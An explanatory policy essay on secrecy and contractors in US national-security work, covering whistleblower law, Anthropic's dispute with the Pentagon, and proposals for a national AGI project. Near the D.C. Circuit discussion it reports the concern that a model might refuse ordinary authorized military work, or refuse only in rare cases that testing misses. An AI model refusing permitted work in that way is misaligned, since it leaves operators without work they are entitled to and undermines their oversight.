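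On paper, an ordinary contractor's employee who reports wrongdoing is in some ways better protected than a federal employee. The contractor's employee can eventually ask a jury for reinstatement and back pay, while a federal employee usually has to go through the Merit Systems Protection Board, which lacked enough members to decide appeals for much of 2025. But the contractor's employee has no protection for going to the press, even with unclassified information.

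Congress excluded the intelligence agencies from the law that protects contractors' employees from retaliation for whistleblowing. An engineer punished for reporting waste on an Army contract could sue, but a colleague at the same company punished for reporting it on a National Security Agency contract could not. In 2018 Congress gave intelligence contractors' employees separate protection against retaliation, but it left enforcement to the president, and an agency head can reject the inspectors general's recommendation.

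Anyone doing classified work also needs a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the reasons for denying one, and courts have generally applied the same rule to themselves. An official can therefore end a whistleblower's job by revoking her clearance, without the company having to fire her for what she reported. She can appeal within the government, and a panel of inspectors general may review her case, but she usually can't get a judge to decide whether the security concerns were a pretext.

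The government has a reason to keep these disputes out of court. Judges and juries would have to weigh classified evidence about whom to trust with secrets, and an employee facing dismissal for carelessness could make a complaint to protect her job. This argument is somewhat weaker for contractors, because a company that wants its contract renewed has a motive unrelated to national security for getting rid of a critic.

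Congress may soon extend contractor whistleblower protections to cover retaliation that a federal employee orders, which matters when an agency can pressure a company to remove someone. The Senate passed the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, which would make this change, in May 2026. The House debated it on November 30 but postponed the vote after a member objected that too few lawmakers were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

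The bill's effect on intelligence work is less certain. An earlier bill of the same name, the U.S. Senate's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025), originally would have deleted the sections of law that exclude intelligence agencies and protected people who refuse to obey an unlawful order. According to congress.wiki (2026), the text that the Senate passed in May mentions the Pentagon's intelligence agencies in its definitions. This suggests that some of their contractors' employees would gain protection, but the House was considering an amended version, so the final law could be narrower.

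### Thomas Drake and Trailblazer

Around 2000, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects and analyzes foreign communications, needed a way to sort through the large volume of internet and mobile phone traffic. A small team of NSA employees had built a prototype called ThinThread for a few million dollars. ThinThread encrypted Americans' information until analysts had legal grounds to read it. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, preferred a larger system called Trailblazer and in 2002 hired the contractor SAIC to lead it. His deputy, William Black, had worked for SAIC before returning to the NSA. The agency abandoned Trailblazer in 2006 after spending, by most estimates, more than $1 billion on it.

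Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official who had earlier worked as a contractor, thought the agency was wasting money and illegally spying on Americans without warrants. He told his superiors and congressional investigators. In 2002 three former NSA employees and Diane Roark, a House intelligence committee staff member, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about the Trailblazer program, and Drake became an important source for the audit that followed. The auditors finished in 2004 and supported much of the criticism, but the government did not release a public version of their report until years later, with most of it blacked out.

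Drake began communicating with a reporter at The Baltimore Sun, which published articles about the agency's problems in 2006. The FBI raided the homes of those who had complained to the inspector general, and then Drake's. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents. The case collapsed in June 2011, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for exceeding his authorized use of a government computer. The judge sentenced him to probation and community service, and told prosecutors that it was "unconscionable" to have put Drake through years of uncertainty.

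Drake's supporters argue that he used the proper channels and that those channels failed. Congress and the inspector general learned about Trailblazer's problems, yet the program continued for years. John Crane, a former official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that his colleagues had improperly helped investigators identify Drake and had destroyed records that might have helped his defense. If so, using the official channel exposed Drake to investigators.

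SAIC never had to answer the audit's criticism of its failing contract in public. In the prosecutors' view, Drake had promised to protect secrets and had no right to take documents home or deal secretly with a reporter because he disliked the outcome. Hayden's defenders argued that ThinThread could not have handled the amount of data the agency needed to process, and officials may reasonably disagree with an audit meant to inform them. These points are fair, but they do not explain why the criticism had to stay secret.

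### Edward Snowden at Booz Allen Hamilton

Edward Snowden has cited Drake's prosecution as a reason for not relying on official channels. In 2013 Snowden worked for Booz Allen Hamilton at an NSA facility in Hawaii. He copied a very large number of classified documents, gave many of them to journalists and fled abroad. The first article, published that June, revealed a secret court order requiring Verizon to give the NSA records of its customers' calls. The government charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since.

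Critics say Snowden barely tried official channels. A 1998 law let employees of intelligence contractors take urgent concerns to an inspector general and, through that office, to the congressional intelligence committees. Snowden said he had raised concerns with colleagues and supervisors, but the NSA released only one relevant email, in which he asked its lawyers whether an executive order could override a statute. A bipartisan House intelligence committee report in 2016 found no evidence that he had tried to report wrongdoing to an authorized official. It also found that he began copying documents in bulk shortly after a dispute with his managers, and that most of what he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy.

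Snowden's defenders answer that the official channels led to people who already knew about the phone records program. The intelligence committees had received briefings on it, a secret court had approved it, and Senator Ron Wyden could not tell the public about it. The 1998 law also gave Snowden no remedy if the company or the agency punished him. President Obama pointed to a directive he had issued in 2012 to protect intelligence whistleblowers, but it did not clearly cover contractors' employees.

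The leak's effect on the courts supports Snowden's defenders. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different NSA surveillance program because the plaintiffs, including lawyers and journalists, could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications. After the Verizon order became public, the American Civil Liberties Union could show, as a Verizon customer, that the NSA was collecting its phone records. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the phone records program was illegal, and Congress ended it in that form.

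Edward Snowden would probably have changed little by reporting the phone program through official channels, but that does not justify his taking files on foreign surveillance that raised no question of American law. His employer, Booz Allen, did not run the phone program, and he would have had much the same trouble reporting it if he had been a government employee. Being a contractor mattered mainly because it left him with even weaker protection against retaliation.

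### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report violations of law, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put nearly $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after news coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns.

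Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would forbid companies to retaliate against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley's office reported that 22 groups had written to support the bill. It went to the Senate's health and labor committee on the day he introduced it, and had not advanced by June 2026. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the proposals before it.

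The bill would probably protect an employee of a cleared AI company who reports an unclassified problem, such as poor security around the company's commercial models. Protecting an employee who reports a problem in classified work is harder. A promise of reinstatement does not authorize anyone to give secrets to a manager or congressional aide who lacks the clearance or a need to know, and secrecy agreements and criminal laws would still apply. If the government revoked the employee's clearance, she might not be able to return to the same work even if she were reinstated. If she sued, the government could claim the state secrets privilege over the evidence that her warning was reasonable.

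Secrecy agreements may also become more common, since the Trump administration has considered greatly expanding agencies' use of them (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*). Virginia Democrats responded in September with a bill to let federal employees sue if they are disciplined for violating such agreements. The bill would not help an engineer at an AI company, whose employer could still require her to sign one agreement to protect its commercial secrets and another, on the government's behalf, before she began classified work.

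## When the government depends on the firm, and when the firm refuses

On some secret programs, only the contractor's staff fully understand the system. Secrecy agreements stop them from revealing what they know, but don't ensure that the government learns it. Officials may then have to take the company's word for what the system can do, and may have nobody else to turn to if the company refuses to continue.

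### The decisions only officials may make

A 1998 law defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. Procurement rules give examples, including commanding troops, setting agency policy, directing intelligence operations and awarding contracts. For unlisted cases, White House guidance from 2011 reserves for officials any decision that commits the government to one course among several when existing policy doesn't already narrow the choice.

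Firms may do work that comes close to this line, and they may also perform what the rules call critical functions. The Congressional Research Service describes these as work, usually long-term, that an agency needs to keep control of its mission. An agency that hires firms for such work is supposed to keep enough of its own people to supervise them.

The rule depends on who makes the final decision, and an official can satisfy it without understanding much. Suppose a firm builds a classified system that scores satellite data from 0 to 100 for signs of a missile launch. Only a military officer may declare an alert, and the system prompts her to consider one at any score above 90. A threshold of 95 would cause fewer false alarms but miss more launches. Choosing between them is a policy decision, and an engineer at the company may have made it while tuning the software. When the system reports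 a score of 93, the officer has a few minutes to act on a number she cannot explain. She makes the final decision, as the law requires, but the engineer has already made most of the judgment by choosing when the system prompts her.

Nobody in this example has broken the rule. The usual remedy is to employ officials who could have challenged the threshold, but these are the people contractors most want to hire. Each one who leaves makes the agency more dependent on the firm for the next contract.

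### What the numbers on intelligence contractors measure

The best-known statistic about intelligence contractors is that they receive 70% of the budget. It comes from a 2006 or 2007 slide presentation, which the Congressional Research Service attributes to the senior procurement official in the office of the director of national intelligence. The figure refers to money spent through contracts, which also pay for satellites, computers and buildings, but people sometimes repeat it as though companies did 70% of the intelligence work.

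The figure is compatible with the agencies' own count for fiscal 2007, in which contractors were 27% of the workforce. For example, an agency could spend $3 billion on its own staff and running costs, $5.5 billion on satellites and computers, and $1.5 billion on contract staff. It would then send 70% of its money to companies, although contract staff might make up only a quarter of the people in its offices.

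Neither number shows how much the agencies depend on the firms, though the 2007 count comes closer because it groups contract staff by type of work. About 27% supported collection and operations, and another 19% supported analysis and production, so nearly half were helping with the main work of intelligence. But "supported" could mean anything from writing an assessment to maintaining the equipment.

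In January 2014, GAO reported that the civilian agencies' later inventories were unreliable, partly because definitions had changed over the years and some cost figures were wrong. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Says Data on Intelligence Contractors Not Reliable*, GAO concluded that the inventories gave no insight into which contractors "could inappropriately influence the government's control over its decisions". GAO could not determine from the agencies' data whether contractors had taken over such decisions.

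Stephanie O'Sullivan, then the second-ranking intelligence official, told the Senate's homeland security committee that the agencies had been cutting the number and cost of these contractors for several years. She also said, "We could not perform our mission without them." The request for the review had come from that committee, not from the Senate intelligence committee, which has more authority over these agencies.

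Contractors also help to supervise other contractors. Procurement rules allow firms to assist with contract management under close watch, and an agency without enough contract managers can hire a firm to fill in. At a 2011 hearing, Senator Daniel Akaka complained of "significant shortfalls" in the agencies' procurement workforce. The Pentagon's security inspectors used contractors in much the same way at their center for lower-risk sites.

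The arrangement can work well if the supervising firm has nothing to gain from the result. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit, advises the government on satellites and may not compete to build them. A commercial firm that monitors one contract while bidding on another has more reason to avoid offending other companies in the industry.

### The Future Imagery Architecture

In 1999 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, chose Boeing to build the next generation under a program called the Future Imagery Architecture. Some of the satellites would take photographs, and others would use radar to see through cloud and darkness. Lockheed Martin had built the photographic satellites for decades. Boeing had never built one, but it offered an ambitious design at an attractive price.

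Philip Taubman of The New York Times published the fullest public account in 2007. By 2002 the program was close to exceeding its $5 billion budget, while Boeing was still sending reassuring reports. Peter Teets, the reconnaissance office's new director, sent in a panel of experts, who found that the program was far behind schedule and would probably cost $2 billion to $3 billion more than planned. They still advised him to continue and to ask for another $700 million. In 2003 a Pentagon task force on space programs judged that the program could not succeed as it then stood.

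John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, canceled the photographic satellites in 2005, and the government went back to Lockheed. Taubman put the loss at $4 billion or more. Other press estimates put spending on the whole program at about $10 billion by then, including the radar satellites, which Boeing kept and which later reached orbit.

Some causes were technical. The design depended on optics that proved very hard to build, and faulty gyroscopes and cables repeatedly stopped work. Suppliers used tin in some parts, although engineers knew that tin can sprout fine whiskers in space and short-circuit electronics. The bid had also been unrealistic, and the government had wanted to believe it. During the 1990s the reconnaissance office had lost many of its experienced engineers, leaving few people who could recognize an unworkable plan, and popular procurement reforms had encouraged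 it to leave contractors alone.

Boeing knew less than it needed to but more than its customer, and that was enough to keep the program going for about three years. Teets's panel shows that the government could learn the truth once it sent qualified people to look. The panel's advice to continue is harder to blame on Boeing, because the country had just been attacked, the old satellites were aging, and no other company was ready with a replacement.

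Secrecy probably made it harder for outsiders to warn of problems, since reporters could not follow the schedule and Lockheed's engineers could not publicly criticize the design. But an unclassified program of the same period had similar problems. The cost of the government's next weather satellites, which Northrop Grumman was developing, roughly doubled despite public hearings and regular GAO reports, and the White House broke up the program in 2010. Both programs gave the contractor wide authority and left the government without enough expertise. The National Security Agency's Trailblazer program also failed in those years.

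### Anthropic's two limits

Boeing promised more than it could deliver, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to sell something it could provide. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, most of which neither side contests.

Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's clearance inspectors had approved Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. The company's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to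 do and could not change a model or shut it off after delivering it.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

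Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive systems. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats implied conflicting views of the company, as a danger to the military and as essential to it.

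Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even unrelated business. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and the author of its memo calling Anthropic a threat, emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote that they were "very close".

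### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law in her case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to its models, and mainly argued that it could no longer trust the company. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also held that the company did not fit the law's definition. She struck down the designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

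On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The 2018 law at issue refers to the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the law as requiring no bad motive. The judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions about AI. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

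Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed alongside words like "sabotage", must involve deception, and that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and being treated as a national security threat.

The majority's concern is real, because a company could train its limits into a future model instead of writing them into a contract. Lin's record weakens the argument, because the Pentagon and outside cloud companies, not Anthropic, test each new Claude model before the military uses it. Testing would probably catch a model that refused ordinary military work, but it might miss one that refused only in rare circumstances. The majority's reading is also very broad, because almost every software company updates its products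 and sets terms for their use.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

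### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon had ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, as Vincent reported. The work on Maven, a Palantir system that sorts and analyzes intelligence, had moved months earlier. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" without affecting operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

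Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy, and the work did overrun its deadline. Even so, the Army could hardly have replaced DuPont at Hanford in seven months. Several companies sell similar general AI models, and the agreements of May 2026 had given the Pentagon a choice of suppliers. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute. A model that a single firm had adapted to secret data over many years would be harder to replace.

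The government still wanted Anthropic's newest technology. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a model Anthropic was offering for cybersecurity. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was among the agencies deploying it.

### Should a company be able to say no?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but the public has no say in who runs Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, wrote in a statement that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

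Another argument is practical. Commanders need to know that their software will work, and a phrase like "mass surveillance" leaves room for disagreement in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. The next firm to refuse might also have worse reasons. In 2022 Elon Musk turned down a Ukrainian request to activate his Starlink satellite internet service around Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. Many people who admire Anthropic's refusal would not want every technology company to have that power.

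The case for allowing refusal begins with the fact that government lawyers usually decide what is lawful in a secret program, often in opinions that the public cannot read. After 2001, Justice Department lawyers approved warrantless surveillance on legal grounds that their successors partly abandoned. Nobody outside the program could contest those opinions in court while it remained secret. A company that the government asks to take part is an outsider that knows what the government wants and can refuse without any official's permission. Anthropic's refusal also led to a public argument about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance before the Pentagon had obtained the terms it wanted.

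Thayer's distinction also helps Anthropic more than he acknowledges. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which is how a company declines business. The Pentagon could have bought from a competitor. It had good reason to stop buying from Anthropic, but much weaker reason to forbid its other contractors from dealing with the company at all. Punishment on that scale discourages other firms from refusing even unlawful requests.

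Refusing is a weaker check after the contract begins. Because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, it depended on the customer to keep its word. According to media reports that Anthropic filed in court, the company raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon cited an executive's questions about an operation abroad as evidence that the company might disable its software, although Amodei had told officials that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

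### Qwest in 2001

Joseph Nacchio, the chief executive of Qwest, a telephone company serving much of the western United States, also reported refusing a secret request. In 2006 USA Today revealed that the National Security Agency had been collecting Americans' call records from telephone companies and that Qwest had declined to take part. Nacchio's lawyer said that the agency had first asked in fall 2001 and that Nacchio had refused after learning that it had no court order and did not want to seek one.

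Court papers unsealed in 2007 described an earlier request, at a meeting in February 2001, months before the September 11 attacks. Nacchio claimed that the agency then punished Qwest by denying it valuable contracts. He made the claim in his defense against insider trading charges, because expecting secret contracts would help explain why he was confident in the company when he sold his shares. A jury convicted him in April 2007. Censors had blacked out much of the court record, so it does not establish what the agency wanted in February. The evidence that Qwest refused to hand over call records is fairly good, but the evidence of retaliation is mostly Nacchio's word.

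Qwest's refusal is easier to defend than Anthropic's. According to its lawyer, Qwest asked the government to get a court order, which would have put the decision before a judge. Anthropic refused uses that a court might well find lawful, because it thought the law was out of date. The law may be out of date, but in a democracy Congress is supposed to update it. But Qwest's refusal did less to inform the public, because its customers didn't learn of it for about five years.

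### To whom the refusing firm answers

Nacchio answered to Qwest's board and shareholders, and neither had any particular duty to protect callers' privacy. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In 2023 it also described a trust whose members hold no shares in the company and would eventually choose most of its board. This arrangement gives directors some protection from investors who want the company to accept a lucrative contract. But the company designed the trust, and the public has no vote on its members.

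Investors usually have reason to prefer agreement with the government. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and Reuters noted that the dispute came ahead of an expected stock offering. Employees may push for refusal. Staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Employees can embarrass their employers or resign, but they cannot make a company keep its limits.

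During the negotiations, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use and kept two, and nobody outside the company and the Pentagon had a say in which ones it dropped. If its directors later decided to accept every lawful use, they would owe the public no explanation.

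## A national AGI project under classified contract

Some people don't want to leave such choices to a company's directors. They want the government to take charge of the most capable AI before a company builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Under the main proposals, companies would still do much of the development, but the government would require security clearances for it, as the Army did with DuPont at Hanford.

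### What the proposals ask for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, published the best-known prediction of a national AGI project in June 2024. In *The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no startup was fit to handle AI much smarter than people. He thought the Pentagon might work with AI companies as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the leading AI firms and cloud providers might form a joint venture with the government. He did not expect officials to seize the companies. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

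Aschenbrenner presents this as a forecast, though he clearly prefers it to the alternatives. He admits in a footnote that his plan is unusually privatized for something he compares to a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons may never possess a finished one. In another footnote, he warns against repeating the Manhattan Project's treatment of Congress and suggests that the Senate confirm the AGI project's key officials. He says little else about oversight and complains that hardly anyone else has worked on it.

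In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The executive branch would get broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give their supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority a military order can carry. The recommendation focused on money and speed and included no plan for oversight.

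Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI spent a year on the practical side, interviewing more than 100 specialists. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) focuses mostly on theft and sabotage, including the danger that Chinese-made parts in data centers could let spies in. They also name oversight as one of the main problems and want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. They ask whether the government should nationalize the labs or put them on contract. They blacked out parts of the published report and randomized the length of the gaps, so readers cannot tell how much is missing.

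A president could use the Defense Production Act to compel the companies' help, as the Pentagon threatened to do with Anthropic in February 2026. The act lets the government make firms accept its orders and fill them ahead of commercial ones, and the commission's DX rating is part of that system. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used another part of the act to make developers of the largest AI models report their training plans and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

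It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to build AGI. Under Commerce Department rules, a firm may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, and an AI company could argue that it has never supplied a model without safeguards. The act also protects firms from liability for harm caused by obeying an order. If courts read that protection broadly, a company compelled by the government would be harder to sue than one that had volunteered.

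### What exists at the end of 2026

The government has not announced an AGI project. It could in principle be running one as an unacknowledged special access program, but a project on the scale Aschenbrenner describes would require hundreds of well-known researchers to move to secure sites, and their colleagues would notice. The public knows only of supply agreements with AI companies, a program for using AI in science, and voluntary arrangements for testing new models.

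Official names can mislead here. In September Trump began calling AI "Super Intelligence", which Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes as an attempt to rebrand the field with an existing technical term. An order he signed on September 29 made the change official (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The "Super Intelligence Force" he announced on October 4 is a task force for coordinating federal policy (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

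The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the nearest thing to a national project. Trump created it in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery, and the government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as uniting 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the national laboratories. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) describes it as a $5 billion effort by July 2026. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year.

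Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", but his department's Genesis Mission is far more open than the original Manhattan Project. The department announces the mission's awards, and outsiders know enough about its budget to argue over it. In November the mission's chief, Darío Gil, disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

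Companies provide part of the Genesis Mission's support. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others put $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits into the mission's consortium. The credits help scientists who could not afford them, but because they are gifts, Congress does not vote on them and auditors have no invoices to check. A national AGI project could also rely on private money. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to be involved because the cost would be so high, yet AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars of their own. A project that needed little public money would not be vulnerable to the threat that got Albert Engel into Oak Ridge.

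The publicly known classified work uses models that companies had already built. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, the Pentagon's eight agreements of May 2026 cover classified networks, and a new task force from U.S. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency is assessing how to run commercial models on the most sensitive ones.

### The testing framework

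The June 2026 order that set up the voluntary framework for testing AI models before release also provides for a classified process to measure their capabilities, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had left the White House, won the 30-day limit on the government's early access while others were pushing for compulsory testing.

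The system may be less voluntary than it looks. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The legal publication Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), described the result as licensing in practice.

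Officials would not say who had seen the White House's finished AI framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). After Protect Democracy sued, the government released 132 pages of records in September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the terms on which companies could join an information clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying the framework's "trusted partners", and the legal authority for the arrangement. The Information reported that the administration declined to produce the key documents.

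The government may have a good reason to hide how it tests a model's hacking skills, because developers could train their models to pass. That reason is much weaker for hiding the program's legal authority. If officials will not disclose which law lets them run a voluntary program, outsiders would be unlikely to learn the legal basis of a secret one.

Companies also made public promises in an accord that Trump signed on September 29 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other firms. Each company agreed to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor and set up a board committee to read the audit reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". He published the text, so anyone can judge whether a company has kept its word,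 but a moral obligation gives nobody grounds to sue. An auditor would also need clearance and the government's agreement to examine a company's classified work.

### The case for a national project

The strongest argument concerns theft. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could keep the weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service. He thinks security will require extreme staff vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection for data centers, much of which only the government can provide.

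Anonymous insiders at American AI companies told Harris and Harris that foreign governments were regularly stealing leading models' weights. The consultants' claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading lab is an inference, but some thefts are on record, including a former Google engineer's theft of AI trade secrets for Chinese firms. One former OpenAI researcher thought the company understood the danger but expected the government to punish poor security only lightly, while falling behind competitors would hurt it far more. If he is right, a classified contract could change that calculation, because a firm with bad security could lose its clearance, provided inspectors had enough staff to find the problem.

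A merged project might also be able to slow down. If tests on a new model gave worrying results and fixing the problem would take three months, a company whose nearest rival was three weeks behind would be tempted to carry on. A single national project six months ahead of its nearest foreign competitor could stop, fix the problem and still be ahead. Aschenbrenner calls this spending some of the lead. The argument depends on the lead being real, and Chinese companies already release models with downloadable weights that trail the best American ones by months.

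The democratic argument is that nobody elected the heads of the AI companies. Courts, elections and military law have long restrained governments, while the structures that AI companies designed to restrain themselves have a short and poor record. OpenAI accepts part of this argument in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which argues that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

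A defender of the project can also point out that the alternative is private development, not an open government program. Under private development, the public has no right to request a company's files, GAO has no contract to examine, and no committee of Congress has a standing right to regular reports. A classified contract would at least bring in a contracting officer, security inspectors and the Pentagon's inspector general. It might not leave the public better informed, however, because private companies are currently free to talk about their work.

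### The case against

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, prefer the Apollo program to the Manhattan Project as a model for developing AGI. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) compares the two efforts, which each cost about 0.4% of national output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to build one weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian, and its technology spread widely. Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be useful in countless fields, so they think the country that applies it best will gain the most and that secrecy would get in the way.

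They also worry about losing public trust. By their count, American nuclear power has caused 11 deaths in 70 years, yet it lost public support partly because people associated it with the bomb. A secret military AGI project might reduce support for AI in the same way. It could also provoke a race with China to build power plants and data centers, which China excels at building.

Apollo is also a useful comparison because companies employed most of the people who worked on it. After a fire killed three astronauts during a launch pad test in January 1967, senators held public hearings. The hearings revealed an earlier internal review that had harshly criticized North American Aviation, the company that built the spacecraft, and made NASA and the company explain themselves within weeks. This suggests that a program can rely on contractors and still be held accountable. However, a foreign government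 that learned about North American's management could not use the information to quickly copy a moon rocket, whereas it could use a stolen AI model immediately.

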